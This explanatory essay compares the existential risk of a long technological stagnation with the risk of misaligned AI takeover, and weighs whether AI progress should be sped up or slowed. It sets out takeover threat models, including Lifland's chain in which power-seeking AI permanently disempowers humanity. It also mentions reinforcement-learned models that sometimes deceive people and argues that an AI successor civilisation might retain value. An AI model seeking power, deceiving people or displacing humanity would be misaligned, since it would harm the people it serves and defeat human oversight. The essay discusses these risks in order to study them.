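*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. So the model supports avoiding stagnation much more clearly than it supports growing as fast as possible.

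### Would richer societies buy enough safety?

The inverted U depends on people acting together to reduce risk once they can afford it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion on the EA Forum, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that countries also pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals. That fear can persist however rich they become. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since a single planner acting for everyone would have no reason to build them. Another commenter welcomed the model but thought it should not change anyone's beliefs much.

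Ordinary incentives also favour developing dangerous technologies over making them safe. As the economist and politician Andrew Leigh explains in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), companies and governments gain profits or strategic advantage from powerful technologies, while much of the benefit of safety goes to other countries and to people not yet born. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which spending more than 8 per cent of output on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile even for people who cared nothing about future generations. Ord estimated that the world spent about 100 million dollars specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because regulation and broader safety measures also help. Even so, the gap is large enough that policy is unlikely to be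 close to optimal.

Poor policy weakens the case for growth but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Even if governments spend nothing on safety, faster growth still shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. But if protection depends on slow political changes that growth does not speed up, the situation is closer to the counterexample in which faster growth is fatal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), however, concludes from the same kind of model that if societies give safety more weight as they grow richer, safety may now deserve more attention than speeding up growth.

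### Does the danger ever end?

Someone who thinks risk is low today may prefer stagnation. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that stagnation might be better if a very high peak of risk lies ahead. Suppose today's risk is 0.1 per cent a century, and reaching safety carries the 35 per cent risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Stagnation would take about 43,000 years to become equally dangerous. Even that is short compared with the future longtermists hope for, and humanity would still have to go through the dangerous period to reach safety. Waiting would make sense if people used the time to lower the peak.

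In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord raises the related problem that faster progress might also bring humanity's end nearer. He values the future by adding up how well things go at each moment. If all later progress happened a year earlier and humanity's end had a fixed date, people would gain an extra year at the high level they had reached by then. But if humanity ends when it invents some fatal technology, the end would also come a year earlier, so there would be no such gain, and a stall would postpone the end.

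Another possibility, modeled by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that a catastrophe can strike at any time until humanity becomes safe. Faster progress would then lower the overall chance of an existential catastrophe. Which description is right depends on how much of the risk comes from having dangerous technologies and how much from inventing them, which nobody has measured.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. In work that Harris (2023) outlines in *Summary*, he challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk, r, is the same in every century and each century that humanity survives has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r) ÷ r. With a 1 per cent risk, that equals the value of 99 centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would add the value of one more century, whatever r is, because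 later centuries would remain as dangerous as before.

Stagnation is a serious existential risk only if continued progress would make humanity safer. If later technology would leave the risk at 1 per cent a century, stagnation wouldn't make humanity any less likely to survive. The only loss would be the better lives that progress might have brought.

Thorstad thinks the inverted U gives little reason to expect this, because the worst risks probably come from technology rather than consumption. That is a good objection to the 2019 model, in which risk rises with consumption, but a weaker one to the 2024 model, in which technology raises risk directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model answers it. Their argument still depends on governments using their growing wealth to control dangerous technology, and Shulman's point about rivalry is a strong reason to doubt that governments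 will do so.

### Collapse and recovery

Civilisation could also collapse without everyone dying. MacAskill puts the chance of a fall to preindustrial technology this century at about 1 per cent, and is about 95 per cent confident that civilisation would then recover. Together these imply a chance of unrecoverable collapse of about 1 in 2,000. His confidence in recovery falls below 90 per cent if people have already used up the easiest-to-reach fossil fuels. With the same 1 per cent chance of collapse, the risk would then be more than 1 in 1,000.

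MacAskill is optimistic about recovery partly because he expects a good deal of knowledge to survive even a nuclear war, in the 230,000 or more libraries of countries without defence ties to nuclear powers. Hiroshima regained roughly its pre-war population within about a decade of the atomic bombing, but it could rely on the rest of Japan. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outside help.

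If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people, about 80 million would remain, which by MacAskill's rough calculation is as many as were alive in 2500 BC. The researcher Matthew van der Merwe warned him against taking too much comfort from this, because a six-year-old who weighs 20 kilograms can be healthy, but an adult whose weight fell to 20 kilograms would die. Small populations can also lose skills. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish.

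Running out of coal is a more specific worry, because coal powered most countries' early industrialisation. In 2010, the coal that miners could reach from the surface held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the world obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Enough remains for another industrial revolution, but a civilisation that stagnated for a long time and kept burning coal could use up the fuel its successors might need, without developing cheap clean alternatives.

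A constant 0.05 per cent risk of unrecoverable collapse per century would add up to about 4.9 per cent over 10,000 years, and a 0.1 per cent risk to about 9.5 per cent. MacAskill's range of 0.1 to 1 per cent for the risk of civilisation ending covers some of the same disasters, so adding the two risks together would count those disasters twice.

A civilisation that recovered might soon collapse again. The person in MacAskill's example was 90 per cent confident that the risk of collapse was only 1 per cent a century. After one collapse, Bayes' theorem implies that they should see an 82 per cent chance that the risk is 40 per cent a century. Their estimate of the chance of another collapse in the century after civilisation returned to today's level of technology would rise from about 5 to 33 per cent. MacAskill notes that the increase would be smaller with more realistic starting beliefs.

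## How stagnation compares with AI risk, and what follows for the pace of AI

Table 6.1 of Ord's *The Precipice*, the best-known list of existential risk estimates, does not include stagnation. Ord puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. He gives 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 to other human-made risks, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. MichaelA explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that the 1 in 50 category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

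Even if the table had included a row for stagnation, the risk listed would probably have been small, because the table covers only a century and most of the danger from a long stall would come later.

### Estimates of AI risk

Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates also assume that humanity will take serious steps to protect itself, and he thinks the total would be about twice as high without them. His 1 in 10 for AI is equivalent to even odds that human-level AI arrives this century and a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it does. MichaelA points out that Ord never precisely defines "unaligned". Ord mostly describes AI systems that seize control, and it is unclear whether his figure includes AI that does what a malicious owner intends or makes nuclear war more likely.

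In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill puts the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent. He says his risk estimates for AI and engineered pathogens are somewhat lower than Ord's, but he thinks stagnation is more likely and is more concerned about a great-power war. He worries much more about bad human values becoming permanent than about misaligned AI taking over.

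MacAskill thinks his biggest disagreement with Ord is about how good the future will be. Ord thinks that if humanity avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries, the odds of something close to the best possible future are roughly even. MacAskill thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 per cent of the best that people could feasibly achieve. He therefore sees over a hundred times more potential in improving the future than in making civilisation last longer.

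Lifland put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 35 per cent. Following a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, he multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. He gave an 80 per cent chance that by 2100 people would be able to build AI that plans strategically and beats humans at tasks that bring power, and an 85 per cent chance that they would have strong incentives to use it. He gave a 75 per cent chance that AI that seeks power but still looks attractive to use would be much easier to build than AI that does not seek power. He gave a 90 per cent chance that some systems would seek power and cause over a trillion dollars in damage, an 80 per cent chance that they would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe.

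0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

Small changes to each probability in a chain like this can change the result a lot. Lowering every probability by 20 percentage points would cut the result to about 7 per cent. Lifland said he could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent after more thought. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 was originally 5 per cent and had risen above 10 per cent by May 2022. Two reviewers of his report, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65 per cent and more than 77 per cent respectively. Samotsvety's combined forecast was 25 per cent by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

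MacAskill and Lifland disagree more about what advanced AI would do than about whether it will arrive. If MacAskill put the chance of transformative AI at about 33 per cent, as Lifland inferred, then his 3 per cent estimate for AI takeover implies a 9 per cent chance of takeover if such AI arrives. Lifland's figures imply 44 per cent. These conditional estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, whereas their forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI differ by a factor of 2.4.

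Some AI safety researchers gave high estimates of extinction risk from AI in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe, so these researchers' views are not a fair sample of expert opinion.

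| | Date | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| MacAskill | 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | over 10% |
| Lifland | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 35% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% |
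| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | over 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% |

### Ranking the two risks

The risk from stagnation is the chance of a stall multiplied by the chance of an existential catastrophe during it. MacAskill's range of hazard rates and his illustrative stall lengths give a 1.1 to 8.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during a stall. Lifland expected a stall to last about 600 years. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a century, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9 per cent.

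| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe during a stall | 1.1–8.1% | 5.9% |
| Risk from stagnation | 0.4–2.8% | 0.3% |
| Risk from misaligned AI takeover | 3% | 35% |

AI ranks first in both columns, though only narrowly at the top of MacAskill's range. He did not publish this calculation himself, but he said in a 2022 EA Forum comment that he and most people working on existential risk thought the large majority of that risk came from AI.

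Lifland's ranking hardly depends on the hazard rate. Even if every stall ended in catastrophe, the risk from stagnation would be 5 per cent, a seventh of his figure for AI. MacAskill's ranking is much less secure. Stagnation would be a greater risk than AI if the chance of catastrophe during a stall were above 8.6 per cent. At the 9.5 per cent a century that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the risk from stagnation would be about 9 per cent, three times his figure for AI.

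Ord's estimates offer another check. In a stalled world, humanity would still face engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage, with a total existential risk of about 3.6 per cent a century on Ord's figures. Combining this with MacAskill's estimates of the chance and length of stagnation gives a risk from stagnation of about 5.7 per cent, still below Ord's 10 per cent for AI.

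These comparisons set a risk spread over as much as 10,000 years against one that falls within a single century. On MacAskill's numbers, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent, the first century of a stall adds only 0.35 percentage points to the total risk. A longtermist cares about later catastrophes almost as much as early ones. But people living through a long stall would have many chances to end it or make it safer, while anyone hoping to prevent an AI takeover this century has a few decades at most.

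The table also treats an AI takeover as a total loss, which MacAskill does not. He argues that AI agents would continue civilisation, and that what matters is how good their civilisation would be. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* similarly argues that an asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and build their own civilisation. Lifland thinks there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this civilisation would be bad, because most goals an AI might pursue would produce almost nothing that humans value.

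This could reverse MacAskill's ranking. If an AI civilisation had a tenth of the value of a human one, his 3 per cent for AI would count as 2.7 per cent, just below the highest figure for stagnation. On Lifland's numbers, the ranking would reverse only if the AI civilisation had more than 99 per cent of the value of a human one.

### Are the AI estimates too high?

Ranking dangers can make the top one look worse than it is. Someone who makes large errors in estimating many threats will overestimate some of them, and those tend to rise to the top of the list. This is called the optimizer's curse. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) tries to estimate how much it matters for existential risk.

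In titotal's simulation, someone ranks 100 threats by their estimated probability. The true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as likely are about a tenth as common. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the top-ranked threat looked about 60,000 times as likely as it was. With only ten threats, the factor was about 1,000.

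These errors exaggerate the danger of poorly understood threats the most. When titotal mixed speculative threats with better-understood ones, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

The curse is real, but its size here depends heavily on the assumption that most threats have a true probability close to 1 in 10 million. titotal thinks this assumed distribution is where the argument is most likely to fail. The simulation also leaves out specific reasons for thinking AI is dangerous. Correcting for the curse would shrink the risk from stagnation too, because MacAskill's hazard rate comes mostly from speculative threats such as engineered pathogens. If the correction applied only to AI, cutting the AI risk tenfold would put it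 below the risk from stagnation on MacAskill's numbers, but on Lifland's the cut would have to be more than a hundredfold.

One critic of *The Precipice* on the EA Forum put AI risk at 1 in 2,000. The critic gave even odds to human-level AI within a century, then a 1 in 10 chance to each of three further steps: AI gains the power to dominate humanity, has a reason to do so, and either kills everyone or stays in control permanently. The critic argued that gaining power takes cooperation and loyalty as well as intelligence, and that an AI need not try to maximise anything. These are fair reasons to doubt the highest estimates. The critic also argued that deep learning systems generalise poorly beyond a single task, but that objection is much weaker now that one model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

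*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such forecasts altogether, because nobody can check them against past human extinctions. Estimates of the risk of a 10,000-year stall are also impossible to check, so the objection casts doubt on both sides of the comparison.

### Whether to speed up or slow down AI

In 2022, MacAskill wrote that speeding up AI could reduce the risk of stagnation, but that he did not know whether it would be good or bad overall. Lifland thought speeding up AI was bad and that speeding up technology in general was roughly neutral. He gave less weight than MacAskill to raising birth rates and conserving coal, because he was more than 90 per cent confident that AI and other technologies would transform the world before coal reserves ran low.

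Transformative AI would probably end stagnation, so delaying it lowers the risk from AI but raises the risk from stagnation. MacAskill's figures imply a 9 per cent chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives this century. If it doesn't, they imply a 52 per cent chance of stagnation, which carries a total risk of 0.6 to 4.2 per cent. The risk looks lower without AI, but people would still have to face the risk from AI once progress resumed after the stall.

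Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk it adds. On MacAskill's numbers, going without transformative AI this century would have to cut the danger from AI by between a sixteenth and nearly a half. On Lifland's numbers, a cut of a thirtieth would be enough. A short delay adds much less risk, only about 0.1 percentage points for ten years at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a century.

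A permanent halt would be far worse. One EA Forum contributor argues that longtermists should worry about advanced AI never being developed. Humanity might then live on Earth for another 100,000 years before an asteroid or supervolcano killed everyone, and nearly all its potential would be lost. The contributor concludes that pausing AI is also risky because it makes stagnation more likely.

If humanity cannot settle other star systems without advanced AI, that is a strong argument against banning it permanently. It is a much weaker argument against delaying it, because lost time matters little to longtermists. A ban would also be hard to maintain for 100,000 years while people still knew how to build AI.

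But a delay could turn into a halt. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding dries up. AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and investors who lost confidence might not come back easily. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

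An AI winter would probably be temporary unless the wider economy stagnated too. AI research has recovered from earlier winters, and better chips would gradually make it cheaper to restart. A pause is more likely to become permanent if it lasts until the population is shrinking and there are fewer researchers to resume the work. A pause with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming permanent would need to lower AI risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

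*Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that society can change even when technology does not. Opposition to nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so it led to more coal burning. If AI stopped improving today, existing systems would still spread disinformation and automate jobs. These harms are real but far from existential, and the post accepts that stopping could still be safer.

By September 2026, some AI companies were themselves calling for slower progress. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes an appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the improvement of AI models, place outside evaluators inside companies and agree on common safety standards. Ferguson distrusts how suddenly nearly everyone came to agree. But Amodei proposes slowing progress, not halting it, so the case against permanent stagnation is only a weak objection to his proposal.

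### What longtermists have prioritised since 2025

By February 2025, MacAskill was more worried about technology advancing too fast. He told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He said AI could drive at least a century of technological progress in a decade, but governments and other institutions would not speed up to match. If the century since 1925 had passed ten times as fast, he said, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come only three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

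He recommended slowing the intelligence explosion, which answers much of the question he had left open in 2022. But he still wanted the economy to grow much faster than it does now, and suggested a rate of about 10 per cent a year.

Later in 2025, he urged effective altruists to make preparing for a world with human-level AI a major part of their work. His illustrative list of priorities included AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, the gradual loss of human influence, engineered pandemics and the governance of space, but not stagnation. He told a reader that the next two decades would more likely than not bring more change than the last couple of centuries. Three years earlier, he had considered stagnation the most likely path for the century. His more recent EA Forum posts discuss subjects such as world government and an international AI project.

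Ord has also stayed focused on risks other than stagnation. Almost four years after his book, he chose to reassess climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice Revisited*. In a November 2025 interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described how AI risk had gone from speculative to serious. Early language models did not pursue goals, but reinforcement learning has since produced models that do, and that sometimes deceive people. Even before Lifland wrote his critique, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, which left at most one in three for stagnation.

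Opinion about AI timelines can change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin describes how forecasts shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened past where they had started. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) argue against planning mainly for the earliest dates.

Stagnation would matter more again if AI progress slowed. MacAskill expects unusually rapid AI progress over the next five to ten years because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If better-than-human AI doesn't arrive within ten years, he thinks the chance of it arriving in any later year will fall sharply. He plans to reconsider his focus on AI after about five years.
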